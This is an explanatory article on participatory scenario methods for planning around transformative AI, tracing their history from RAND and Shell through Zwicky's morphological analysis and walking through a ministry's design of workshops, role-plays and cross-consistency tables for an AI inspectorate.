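# Participatory scenario methods for planning around transformative AI

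## What participatory scenario methods are and where they came from

In participatory scenario methods, a group prepares for an uncertain future by working out several accounts of how events might go and considering what each would require. Military planners began to use such methods in the 1950s, oil companies around 1970, and groups concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) within the past decade. The AI exercises deal with questions such as what governments would do if a few companies came close to building systems that could do most paid work. Some exercises are structured discussions, and some consist largely of filling in a table and cutting it down. In others, participants take roles such as president of the United States or head of a technology company and play out the consequences.

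### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use it to prepare, not to predict, whereas a forecaster commits to what will probably happen, as a single figure, a range or a probability. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions in the literature and settled on a broad one, in which a scenario describes a possible future state, tells the story of how it might come about, or both. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, considers the field's complaints about confused definitions overdone, and defines scenarios as possible and plausible narratives about the future and the external forces at work in it, produced in sets of meaningful alternatives. The reference to external forces fits AI awkwardly, since some of the people who plan around AI also build or regulate it.

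Researchers agree on what a scenario is, but not on how to make one. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat an earlier writer's verdict of "methodological chaos", and Bishop and colleagues sort the techniques into eight categories with 23 variations. A few of these techniques attach probabilities to scenarios, and one category contains only the expected future, so scenario methods partly overlap with forecasting. Most of the AI work is clearly distinct from forecasting, though, because it explores what could happen.

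The best-known argument for preferring several scenarios to one forecast comes from Pierre Wack, an economist who headed the business environment division of Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow's world will resemble today's, so their large errors cluster at turning points, when planners most need help. For example, in the summer of 1981 the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

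AI poses a further difficulty because experts disagree about the odds. Avin (2024) observes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of the available methods, that expert predictions about AI tend to fare poorly and that disagreement between experts can paralyse the people they advise. For example, if a ministry is deciding whether to set up an inspectorate for the largest AI training runs, one adviser might put the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities within five years at 5 per cent and another at 50. Neither believes the average, 27.5 per cent. The ministry can instead describe two futures, one with a sudden jump and one with slower progress, and ask how the inspectorate would do in each, including whether it could hire in time and whether its legal powers would still cover the systems that mattered. The ministry can adopt measures that hold up in both futures without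 settling the advisers' disagreement. The disagreement still matters for other measures, because how much to spend on guarding against a future depends on how likely one thinks it is, and even calling a scenario "plausible" is a rough judgement of its probability.

Wack wanted planners who write several scenarios to separate what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and further downstream some days later. A half-built data centre would be a loose equivalent in AI.

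### What counts as transformative

People use the term *transformative AI* in more than one sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four existing definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels to replace them. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

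Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI, without a qualifier, could affect most important aspects of life and society, with an impact comparable to that of general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends once thought irreversible, with an impact comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

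These definitions refer to a technology's potential, so a system can qualify before it has changed anything. They do not require it to think like a human or to match one at every task. In 2016 the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky used "transformative AI" more narrowly, for systems comparable in effect to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is roughly the top level here. Two people in a workshop can therefore agree that transformative AI will arrive within ten years while one means a change like the spread of electricity and the other a change like the end of hunter-gatherer life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether the lower levels will come first and serve as a warning, and they point out that preparation would look quite different if those levels did not.

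### From RAND to Shell

Accounts of scenario planning usually begin with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. In the 1950s Kahn began describing the future in stories written as though by people living in it, first about the aftermath of nuclear war. Bishop and colleagues class this as "genius forecasting" because it relied on Kahn's intelligence and self-assurance, backed by RAND's research, and had little method that others could follow. SRI's *Scenario planning*, a page of company history, credits Kahn with originating the technique and places SRI, then the Stanford Research Institute, among the first to formalise it for businesses and governments. In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel founded a separate school, *la prospective*.

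Shell turned to scenarios because its own long-range studies had undermined its planning system, which looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. An experimental study of the year 2000 led the company to expect that expansion could not continue and that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and applied his method to two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil regime or keep it. Combining the possible outcomes gave four scenarios.

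These early scenarios were little use because, Wack recalled, combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. But the planners did gain a better sense of how the forces in the oil market affected one another and which outcomes were nearly certain. By September 1972 they were showing Shell's top management a family of scenarios in which the oil supply was disrupted in 1975. The actual disruption came earlier, in the autumn of 1973.

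This episode made the method famous. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls it perhaps the most famous case of scenario analysis and credits the technique with helping Shell outperform its competitors. The fullest account is by Wack, who was not a neutral witness. He admits that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, and this admission deserves more weight than the success story. Wack concluded that a good document changes little, and that managers have to rebuild their understanding of the business themselves, using material from planners. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article adds that Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future.

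### Why four scenarios are too few

Although Wack was disappointed with the four-cell grid, it became the default technique after Peter Schwartz popularised it in a best-selling 1991 book. A group chooses two uncertainties, reduces each to two extremes, crosses them to form a grid, and writes a story for each of the four cells. Bishop and colleagues consider the technique excellent but regret that many practitioners know no other.

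When applied to AI, a two-by-two grid soon has too few cells to separate importantly different futures. Suppose a group chooses as its axes the speed of progress (gradual or sudden) and an international agreement to limit the most dangerous development (present or absent). The cell with sudden progress and no agreement includes a future in which one company is years ahead and guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. It also includes one in which spies have copied the weights and four developers reach the same point within weeks of one another. A government would want to deal with one firm in the first case and prevent a war in the second, but both futures share a single story in the grid.

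Both futures are plausible enough to plan for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about competition between states and companies to build radically transformative AI. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games, and several teams often reached the goal at the same time. Disruptions to chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it. Players' actions are reasonable evidence about which factors a group should have on its list, though only weak evidence about what governments and firms will do.

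The group could instead consider five factors: speed, agreement, number of leading developers, security of weights and supply of chips. Each factor is a *parameter*, and each way it can turn out is a *state*. If every parameter has three states, an agreement might be absent, signed but hard to verify, or enforced. Choosing one state for each parameter gives a *configuration*, the skeleton of a scenario, and there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 of them. A grid built on the extremes of speed and agreement has four cells, each combining the 27 configurations that the other three parameters allow, so it covers 108 configurations. It leaves out the other 135, in which speed, agreement or both take the middle state. These include every future with a signed agreement that is hard to verify, and the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found that trust was difficult and deception common even with agreements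 in place.

Listing more factors does not answer Wack's complaint, however. Five obvious uncertainties are as unhelpful as two if nobody has studied how they affect one another. Nor can anyone plan with 243 stories, and Wack came to think that even the six scenarios of 1972 had been far too many. A group that considers more factors therefore also needs a disciplined way to narrow down the combinations.

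### Zwicky's box and the war game

The larger table already existed in a quite different field. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a procedure for finding every possible solution to a problem, including those nobody would otherwise think of. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) dates his "morphological approach" to the late 1940s, though *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) describes him advancing it from the early 1930s. Zwicky listed the parameters of a problem, listed the values each could take, and examined the combinations. The two-by-two grid is the smallest useful case of this method, with two parameters that each take two values. A simplified version of one of Zwicky's own tables has three columns, for the forms in which energy starts, is transmitted and is stored.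 Five forms of energy in each column make 125 combinations. Chemical to thermal to kinetic is an internal combustion engine driving a flywheel, while other combinations may not correspond to any machine that has been built.

Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland independently adapted the approach to scenarios by adding a test that removes configurations whose parts cannot coexist. Working through the configurations still took a lot of labour. When Swedish defence researchers studied the future of the country's bomb shelters, their original table of ten parameters had more than 100,000 configurations, and even a reduced table of six had 2,304. In 1995 the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where Tom Ritchey worked, developed software to handle tables of this size, and Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, counts more than 100 projects since then. Ritchey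 argues for the method because social and political factors are hard to measure, partly because the people involved think about their own situation and act on what they think. Analysts then have to work directly with judgement, and the table at least records who judged what to be possible.

Role-play as a scenario method comes from the military, which has long used wargames to train officers and explore future conflicts. Bishop and colleagues trace role-playing scenarios to games of the 1950s in which the American and probably the Soviet military simulated the tensions and negotiations leading to a nuclear attack. Much of the expertise has stayed inside military universities and think tanks, each with its own practice, so there is no standard manual for newcomers. For AI, a table of configurations can show that an agreement and a race could coexist, but role-play can also explore how a government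 might react on discovering that its rival has cheated. When Avin surveyed the field, he found few role-plays about AI and an unmet need for realistic ones. That finding led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, which began in 2018 as an unstructured role-play and was given a fixed structure the following year.

### Three kinds of exercise

These histories leave a planning group with three kinds of exercise to choose from.

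| | What goes in | What participants do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario workshop | A question, a time horizon, background on trends, and people who know different parts of the problem | Discuss which forces matter, develop a few storylines and argue about what each implies | A handful of written scenarios and their implications for a decision |
| Morphological analysis | A precisely worded problem and specialists who can define its parameters | Name the parameters and states, then judge which states can exist together | A reduced set of configurations, from which the group chooses skeletons for scenarios |
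| Role-play | An opening scenario, roles with aims and resources, players and a facilitator | Decide in turns what their actors do as the situation changes | A sequence of moves and consequences, and the players' reflections on it |

A group can use these methods in sequence. A workshop may suggest the parameters for a morphological table, and a configuration from the table may become the opening scenario of a role-play. The methods also differ in their practical difficulties. Avin notes that it is hard to get experts and stakeholders to commit time to a workshop, and that tutoring non-experts takes considerable effort. In a role-play, gaps in the group's knowledge can slow or derail the conversation, and much depends on the facilitator's skill.

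None of these methods has to be participatory in any strong sense. An analyst can write scenarios alone, as Kahn did, or fill in a morphological table alone. A method is participatory when its content comes from the participants. In a workshop they mainly supply knowledge, such as how an export licence works or what a laboratory's security team can detect. In a morphological analysis they supply judgements about which conditions can coexist, and in a role-play they supply decisions. An exercise is not participatory in this sense if the organisers could have written the result before anyone arrived.

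The result therefore depends partly on who takes part. Avin says that even when governments gather expert evidence through formal exercises, the results depend heavily on which experts are involved. Ritchey made use of this by giving identical morphological tables to different groups, then bringing the groups together to discuss where their judgements differed. The comparison helped clarify the policy problem and gave some indication of how a group's make-up affects what its members consider possible.

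## Setting the question and choosing the participants

Much depends on who comes, but a group that has time should settle four things before inviting anyone: whose plan the exercise will inform, which decision is still open, what period the exercise covers and what the day is for. Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* describes a case where the invitations came first. The World Economic Forum and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, invited about 90 people to an online workshop on good futures with AI before anyone had designed the exercises, and the designers then had two weeks to do so.

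### Whose plan, which decision, what period

In the earlier example of the ministry planning an inspectorate for AI training runs, the official who will draft the plan needs to attend the workshop, or at least to have said what she will do with the results. The question should be one whose answer could change her draft, such as "Should the inspectorate have the power to stop a training run, and what staff would it need to use that power?" "What will AI mean for the country?" is too loose, because no answer would help her choose between options. The decision also has to be open. If the minister has already announced the inspectorate, a workshop on whether to create it wastes everyone's time, though its powers may still be undecided.

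*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes an exercise with a question of about the right size. The municipal energy and environment company in the Swedish city of Borås wanted to know how to design its future recycling systems. Ten of its twelve managers spent a day on scenarios set in 2045. For each scenario, they asked which capabilities the company would need to develop and which deserved less attention, and the facilitators used the answers in a roadmap.

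The period the scenarios cover should depend on the decision they are meant to inform. If the law creating an inspectorate takes two years to pass and recruiting its staff takes another year, scenarios that end after eighteen months cannot test the inspectorate. A twenty-year horizon suits planning for recycling plants but causes problems with AI. Participants who expect radically transformative AI within five years will describe a world in which today's ministries hardly matter, while others will describe better software. The organisers can reveal this disagreement by fixing two dates, say three and eight years ahead, and asking participants what AI can do at each.

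### What the day is for

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common division of scenarios by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how a group can reach a target. A planning group has to define its purpose more specifically, because exploring, testing a plan, teaching and reaching agreement each call for a different format.

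An exploratory exercise should leave the endings open and bring different kinds of people together. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, ran such a workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks, mainly to gather a wide range of ideas rather than to measure something. Over three sessions, small groups proposed a hypothetical AI capability, considered how it could go wrong, and worked out how a government agency could introduce it safely. The organisers explained the whole sequence at the start, so participants knew they would get a chance to fix the problems they raised. Batalis and colleagues think this made participants more candid.

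To test a plan, the organisers have to bring one that is detailed enough for participants to judge whether it would fail. They can prepare the scenarios beforehand and spend the day discussing whether, in each one, the inspectorate could hire engineers or get into a data centre. People who would have to carry out the plan are more useful here than people with striking views about the future. Ready-made scenarios also suit teaching, where the main result is what participants learn, and the discussion afterwards deserves as much time as the exercise.

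Agreement is the most demanding purpose. Participants need the authority to commit their organisations, or at least the standing to argue for the result there, and they usually work backwards from a future they want. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial example, in which 18 experts on the semiconductor industry described an ideal future and listed what governments, companies, universities and others would have to do to reach it. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues concede that the results lack the institutional detail needed to make these measures work. Exploring and agreeing also fit badly into one day, because people who must sign something at the end of it have a reason to stop raising awkward futures.

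### How much say participants have

Participants can be given very different amounts of power. Barnett and colleagues adapted a four-step scale that Delgado and colleagues had proposed for participatory AI design, and applied it to computing research. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the effects of emerging technologies. This search and four papers added by hand gave 555 records. Two researchers screened abstracts in batches until they agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and one of them then screened the remaining 355. They excluded 436 records based on the abstracts and another 60 based on the full texts, which left 59 papers. AI was the main subject of 21, all but one of them published in 2022 or later.

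| Degree of participation | What participants can do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Rank, choose between or comment on finished options | 21 | Experts in 19, experts and non-experts together in 2 |
| Included | Alter options that the researchers drafted | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, both together in 6, language models in 2 |
| Collaborating | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, both together in 7 |
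| Sharing or holding control | Design the process and decide its outcome, at least as the researchers' equals | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

In the other three papers the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios themselves. Experts, meaning people with a professional background in the technology or its field of use, wrote the scenarios alone in 27 papers, non-experts alone in 12, and the two groups together in 15. (The review's discussion gives the share of jointly written papers as 27 per cent, but 15 out of 59 is 25 per cent.) Barnett and colleagues conclude that non-experts played a crucial part in 64 per cent of the papers. That is generous, because the figure includes papers in which non-experts only evaluated what experts had written. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what stakeholders need and value, and papers with this aim tended to use the weakest form of participation.

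The review shows what the degrees mean in practice. In one study, social-housing tenants could adapt the researchers' proposed future to their own homes. In another, ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings and discussed which technologies they would want there, so they could raise needs that no researcher had listed. The review covers only one library of academic papers, so it cannot show how ministries or companies run their exercises.

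Consultation may be enough for the ministry to find mistakes in a draft. But people who only comment on finished scenarios have little opportunity to say that the scenarios leave out the factor that matters most. The ministry cannot hand over a decision that the law assigns to the minister, but it can give participants control over part of the exercise by letting them choose some of the futures in which its plan must work.

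### Whom to invite

Batalis and colleagues looked for four kinds of expert. People who work where the technology would be used know which problems are worth solving, and technologists know what systems can do and what further progress would require. People who run or advise on similar programmes know where implementation gets stuck, and security specialists know what an adversary would want. The organisers tried to put at least one of each in every group of four or five. For the inspectorate, a group might contain an analyst of chip supply, a researcher who has trained large models, an official who has set up a regulator and someone who has protected model weights from theft. Without such people, factual mistakes go unchallenged. But specialists have professional reasons to think their own subject matters most, and expert panels are prone to biases too.

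Officials know what the law allows, how long appointments take and which budget would cover the cost. They also have a stake in their department's existing remit, and may be unable to say on the record that a government policy would fail. Without them, the group can easily recommend something no public body has the power to do.

Company staff are the hardest participants to decide about. They know what their employers are building and how safeguards work in practice, but their employers stand to gain or lose from the plan. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, excluded industry experts from its work on advanced AI. In contrast, half of the 18 semiconductor experts came from industry, and two companies, Infineon and Sony, helped organise the workshop. A ministry could ask company staff to supply facts and criticise scenarios, but not to choose the recommendations.

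The conflict is smaller when the plan is the company's own. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a 90-minute session in which eight employees of one firm went through 14 requirements connected with the EU's AI Act. They worked in three groups balanced by knowledge and seniority, with an outside co-facilitator. Spreading senior staff across the groups keeps authority from being concentrated in one, but it may also put a senior colleague in every junior employee's group.

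People whom AI will affect know things that officials and engineers don't. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), managers and workers took examples from their own working lives and wrote fiction about how events might have gone if an AI "clone" had replaced the manager. The method brought out conflicts and unspoken uses of power that a job description would omit. Affected people often have the least time for workshops, even though they have the most direct interest in the outcome, so organisers should pay them. Each participant in this study received a $30 gift card. When affected people are absent, others speak for them, as the semiconductor experts did when they discussed hazards to workers deep in the supply chain. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues recommend repeating that exercise with those workers and with communities near mines and factories.

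Fiction writers can turn "unequal access to AI" into a particular child at a particular school, which makes it much easier to notice what a scenario has left out. However, they want a good story, and good stories need trouble, so they may draw a group towards disaster scenarios unless the organisers encourage positive ones.

### Assigning the mood of a future

In May 2026, SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster, and the science-fiction bookshop Otherland asked 17 people to imagine the year 2036. According to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), one participant was working on a doctorate, another ran AI for a firm in Bavaria and a third had retired from IT. One small group had to write a dystopia, one a utopia and one an ambivalent future, each with a coach from science fiction. The scenarios had to be plausible and concrete.

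The dystopian group's scenario began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended at an Olympic ceremony in Berlin, where the crowd watched giant screens because the real Games were being held elsewhere. In the ambivalent future, children at one school learned with a public AI system while richer parents at another paid for better models. The utopian group also wrote about schools, where AI freed teachers to concentrate on ethics and debate.

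Hermann (2026), in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, describes coaching the utopian group. Its members listed the AI applications they would like, then sketched a day in the life of a teenager called Kai. To make the scenario coherent, they had to include breaking up monopolies, socialising technology profits and introducing a basic income. The workshop lasted three hours, one of which was for building the scenario. One participant told Hermann that he had never thought so positively about the future. This is a single remark reported by the group's own coach, and it concerns the participant's outlook rather than any later decision.

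Assigning moods ensures that somebody works on the good future, which SCRIPTS's organisers suspected was the hardest to construct. But the futures may still have the same causes, and a planner needs to know what would lead to different ones. All three were also modest compared with the definitions of transformative AI. Robot doctors and AI tutors would change daily life, but none of the reported scenarios involved a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The ban on miracles may have contributed, since what people count as a miracle depends on what they already believe about AI. A ministry that wants to plan for radical change should tell at least one group to assume it will happen.

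The organisers of the online workshop asked its 90 participants to imagine a positive future, as raw material for a film competition. Economists, technologists, academics and science-fiction writers first discussed what would become abundant and what would become scarce. They then designed a dashboard of things society should optimise, and another group looked for ways optimising them would go wrong. Next they told a story in four headlines: an obstacle, a hopeful development, a setback and a success. While they described the institutions of their world, the organisers announced an earthquake there and asked how those institutions coped. Finally, each participant played someone living in that world.

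The designers knew that fixing the ending could prevent the surprises that make scenario work worthwhile. Participants had to defend their worlds against criticism from another group and against the earthquake, but the last headline had to report success, so no group could conclude that the obstacle was too great. That restriction is acceptable for film-makers, but a ministry needs to know when a plan fails. Techdirt calls the event a striking success based on participants' feedback, which is weak evidence of whether it would help anyone plan.

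### A day's agenda

Sixteen people in four mixed groups could test the inspectorate in a day, with a facilitator and a note-taker for each group.

| Time | Activity | What the organisers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:20 | The official explains the decision, the period and how she will use the results; the facilitator previews the day | A one-sentence question on the wall |
| 09:20–09:40 | Everyone writes down, alone, what could make the inspectorate fail | Cards, collected before discussion |
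| 09:40–10:30 | Groups read a ready-made scenario and practise asking what it would require of the ministry | Questions about the draft plan |
| 10:30–10:45 | Break | |
| 10:45–11:45 | Each group builds a different future from the cards and a short briefing | A dated sequence of events |
| 11:45–12:15 | Groups present; others point out what could not happen | Corrections |
| 12:15–13:15 | Lunch, while facilitators write up the scenarios | Four one-page drafts |
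| 13:15–14:15 | Groups swap futures and try out the inspectorate in someone else's | Failures, with reasons |
| 14:15–14:30 | Break | |
| 14:30–15:15 | The facilitator announces a shock, such as the theft of a leading model's weights | Changes to the plan |
| 15:15–16:00 | Everyone compares which measures hold up in all four futures | A short list, with conditions |
| 16:00–16:30 | Everyone writes down, alone, what they still disagree with; the official says what she will take back | Dissent and a next step |

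The hour-long sessions follow Batalis and colleagues, the practice scenario comes from the Swedish study, and the swap and the shock are adapted from the online workshop. Groups whose members know little about AI will need more preparation. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that spent its whole first day on talks and panels and began co-creation on the second. But longer events are harder to attend. The semiconductor workshop had 13 people in its groups on the first day and 11 on the second, which implies that only about six of the 18 participants came to both. Sending a briefing a week ahead is easier, provided people read it.

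### Language models as helpers and as panels

A language model is an obvious choice for the lunchtime write-up, and the Swedish managers tried something similar. Each group chose one future direction for each of seven themes, such as energy supply or who manages waste, and named the combination. While the managers listened to a presentation, a facilitator turned their choices into prompts for ChatGPT, which drafted the scenarios. The groups then discussed the drafts, and the facilitators revised them. Some managers disliked a trend that one draft presented as good news, and this started a useful argument.

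Persson and colleagues wanted to know whether people who help to create a scenario feel that it belongs to them, because managers seldom act on material they regard as someone else's. Six of the ten participants answered a survey some weeks later. On a scale from 1 to 5, five of them gave 4 and one gave 3 to the statement that creating a scenario had made them start to feel ownership of it, an average of about 3.8. They rated the clarity of the method at 3.5 and the value ChatGPT added at 4.3. No comparison group wrote its own scenarios or worked with a human writer, so the feeling of ownership may come entirely from choosing the ingredients rather than from using the model. Persson and colleagues regard the study as a pilot, and point out that participants could not inspect the model's choices any more than those of the writer it replaced.

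*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, used one language model in place of human participants. The model first played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. These simulated experts agreed on 15 factors with three states each and scored how strongly each state would promote or hinder the others. Software then ran 10,000 simulations, and the same model played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and households, who chose one pathway. A last simulated panel turned that pathway into numbers for energy models. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the stated reason for a choice.

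The demonstration shows that the whole procedure can be run, and random changes to the scores gave some idea of how sensitive the scenarios were to them. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel, so we don't know whether real experts would have listed the same factors or real trade unionists would have accepted the compromise. The arguments between the simulated experts are weak evidence of real disagreement, because one model wrote every side and was told to be critical. Ross and Ross suggest varying the mix of stakeholders to see how this affects the chosen pathway, but that would show how the model portrays industry or campaigners, not what those people would do.

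Before the real panel meets, the ministry's staff could still use a simulated one to look for factors they have overlooked or to test whether an exercise breaks down halfway. But a simulated panel cannot supply what a ministry invites people for, such as an inspector's memory of a company that refused access, or a commitment from someone with the authority to keep it.

### How a badly prepared exercise shows

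Organisers who recruit through a single network may find it hard to notice, because the workshop runs smoothly. Separate groups list the same uncertainties in similar words, and nobody has to explain an abbreviation. Even careful recruiters can end up with a narrow group. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues balanced academia, industry and policy, but most of their participants lived in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and few were women. The group's proposals included a "One Voice" strategy for Europe. It may be a good idea, but a group recruited in Taiwan would probably have started with a different one. Organisers can ask each invitee to name someone who would disagree with them, and then invite some of those people too.

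Notes from a session can show that one speaker dominated it. Ross and Ross cite a known weakness of human panels: a consensus may reflect one person's influence, and the records seldom mention dissent. If a group's scenario closely follows the first speaker's opening remarks and the ideas on the morning's cards never reappear, the others have probably deferred. Private notes at the end of the day help to show whether they changed their minds or merely stopped arguing.

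When a question presupposes its answer, all the scenarios tend to reach the same outcome. The simulated stakeholders in the German study were instructed to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, so their choice of such a pathway is not evidence that real stakeholders want it. Before sending invitations, organisers can write down the result they would least like to receive and check that the exercise could produce it. For the ministry, that result might be four futures in which the inspectorate makes no difference.

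## Building scenarios by morphological analysis

The ministry's one-day workshop gave each group an hour to build a future by talking. Morphological analysis replaces most of that conversation with a table, which takes longer but covers far more possibilities. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, explains why the extra time might be worthwhile. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and about half of these influences usually matter, so anyone composing a scenario in their head has to weigh some 45 relationships at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and later research suggests the limit is even lower.

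Morphological analysis requires a group to think about the problem. Its members decide which factors to include, which conditions can coexist and which combinations to develop into scenarios. They make these decisions one at a time and leave a record that other people can dispute. Herman Kahn, by contrast, held that formal techniques distract people from thinking about the problem.

### Choosing parameters and defining states

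The group begins by listing driving forces, the factors that could change how its plan turns out. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends ranking them by importance and uncertainty. Those that rank high on both make good parameters. A factor that is important but nearly certain belongs in the briefing that all the scenarios share.

Six or seven parameters are enough for a morphological table. Russell Rhyne set this limit in his version of the method so that people could grasp a configuration as a whole, according to *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017), a study of how humanity might discover extraterrestrial life. Voros recommends making the parameters as independent of one another as possible, which widens the range of futures the table covers.

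Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, defends some overlap between parameters. In the Swedish study of bomb shelters, one parameter, taken from a technical feasibility study, concerned where to put the shelters. Another, taken from a government policy programme, concerned what people were entitled to. "Only largest cities", a value of the first, contradicts "all get same shelter quality", a value of the second. A modeller who had removed the overlap beforehand would have hidden a real conflict in the policy.

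The states of a parameter should be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Each state also needs a test that people who disagree about AI would apply in the same way. For example, "good security" is too open to interpretation, so a better state is "no developer or government has confirmed that an outsider holds a copy of the weights", although this would miss an undetected theft.

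Suppose the ministry fixes a date eight years ahead and chooses three parameters. It defines a leading model as one that scores within an agreed margin of the best model on an agreed set of tests, and a host state as a country where a developer has trained a leading model.

| Parameter | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host states | One | Two | Three or more |
| Agreement | None: no host state has promised to limit leading models | Promised: at least one has, but no two host states fully inspect each other | Inspected: at least two have, and each inspects every site in the other that runs a leading model |
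| Weights of the best model | Held: no confirmed copy outside the developer | Copied: a confirmed copy outside, but no public download | Public: anyone can download them |

### Judging the pairs

The number of configurations, C, is the product of the numbers of states:

C = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here n is the number of parameters, v₁ is the number of states of the first parameter, and so on. The ministry's table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations.

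Nobody has to inspect them one by one, because a configuration fails as soon as any two of its states cannot coexist. In *cross-consistency assessment* the group therefore judges pairs of states from different parameters. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parameters, and each needs a block of cells, one for every way of combining a state of one with a state of the other. The total number of cells, D, is the sum of these blocks:

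D = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every pair of parameters i and j, counting each pair once

For the ministry, D = (3 × 3) + (3 × 3) + (3 × 3) = 27. In a table this small, judging pairs takes as many decisions as judging whole configurations, but as parameters are added, the number of configurations grows much faster than the number of pairs. Ritchey gives figures for parameters with four states each.

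| Parameters | Configurations | Pair cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 48 |
| 4 | 256 | 96 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 240 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 448 |

Each new four-state parameter multiplies the number of configurations by four, while the number of cells in the cross-consistency matrix, which compares states in pairs, grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Large tables would be impractical if analysts had to check every configuration individually. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) presents a table for advanced AI with more than 15 million configurations.

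The ministry's finished matrix might look like this:

| | None | Promised | Inspected | Held | Copied | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| Two hosts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Three or more | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| None | | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Promised | | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Inspected | | | | yes | yes | **no** |

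The group has ruled out two pairs. Host states cannot inspect each other if there is only one. The group also judges that full inspection cannot coexist with public weights, because inspectors would have to find every company running a downloaded copy. Each exclusion removes three configurations, one for each state of the remaining parameter. Both remove the configuration with one host, full inspection and public weights, so counting it once gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 configurations removed, which leaves 22.

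The subtraction applies only because the two exclusions are in different blocks. If the group had ruled out Inspected with one host and Inspected with two hosts, no configuration could contain both pairs, so the exclusions would have removed six configurations.

A single "no" removes far more configurations in a bigger table. With eight parameters of four states each, it removes 4,096 of the 65,536, so one careless judgement can wrongly discard thousands. Ritchey advises asking, before starting on any block, whether its two parameters constrain each other directly. If they don't, the group leaves the whole block open and moves on. The number of host states and the fate of the weights, for example, don't directly constrain each other. A participant might object that public weights don't go with a single host, because publishing the weights would help other countries catch up, but that only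 makes the combination less likely. Ruling it out would remove two more configurations and leave 20. Ritchey warns that beginners often look for incompatibilities in every block and so rule out futures that could happen.

The share of configurations that survives is a rough check on this. According to Ritchey, the assessment typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of a table's configurations, but tables about the distant future often stay large because few long-term developments can be excluded with confidence. The ministry's example loses less than a fifth. If a table about AI eight years ahead loses 99 per cent, the group has probably been crossing out whatever it doesn't expect.

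### Impossible, implausible or unwelcome

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for ruling out a pair. One is logical contradiction, as between mutual inspection and a single host state. Such a contradiction follows from the definitions alone, so new evidence cannot overturn it, though new definitions might.

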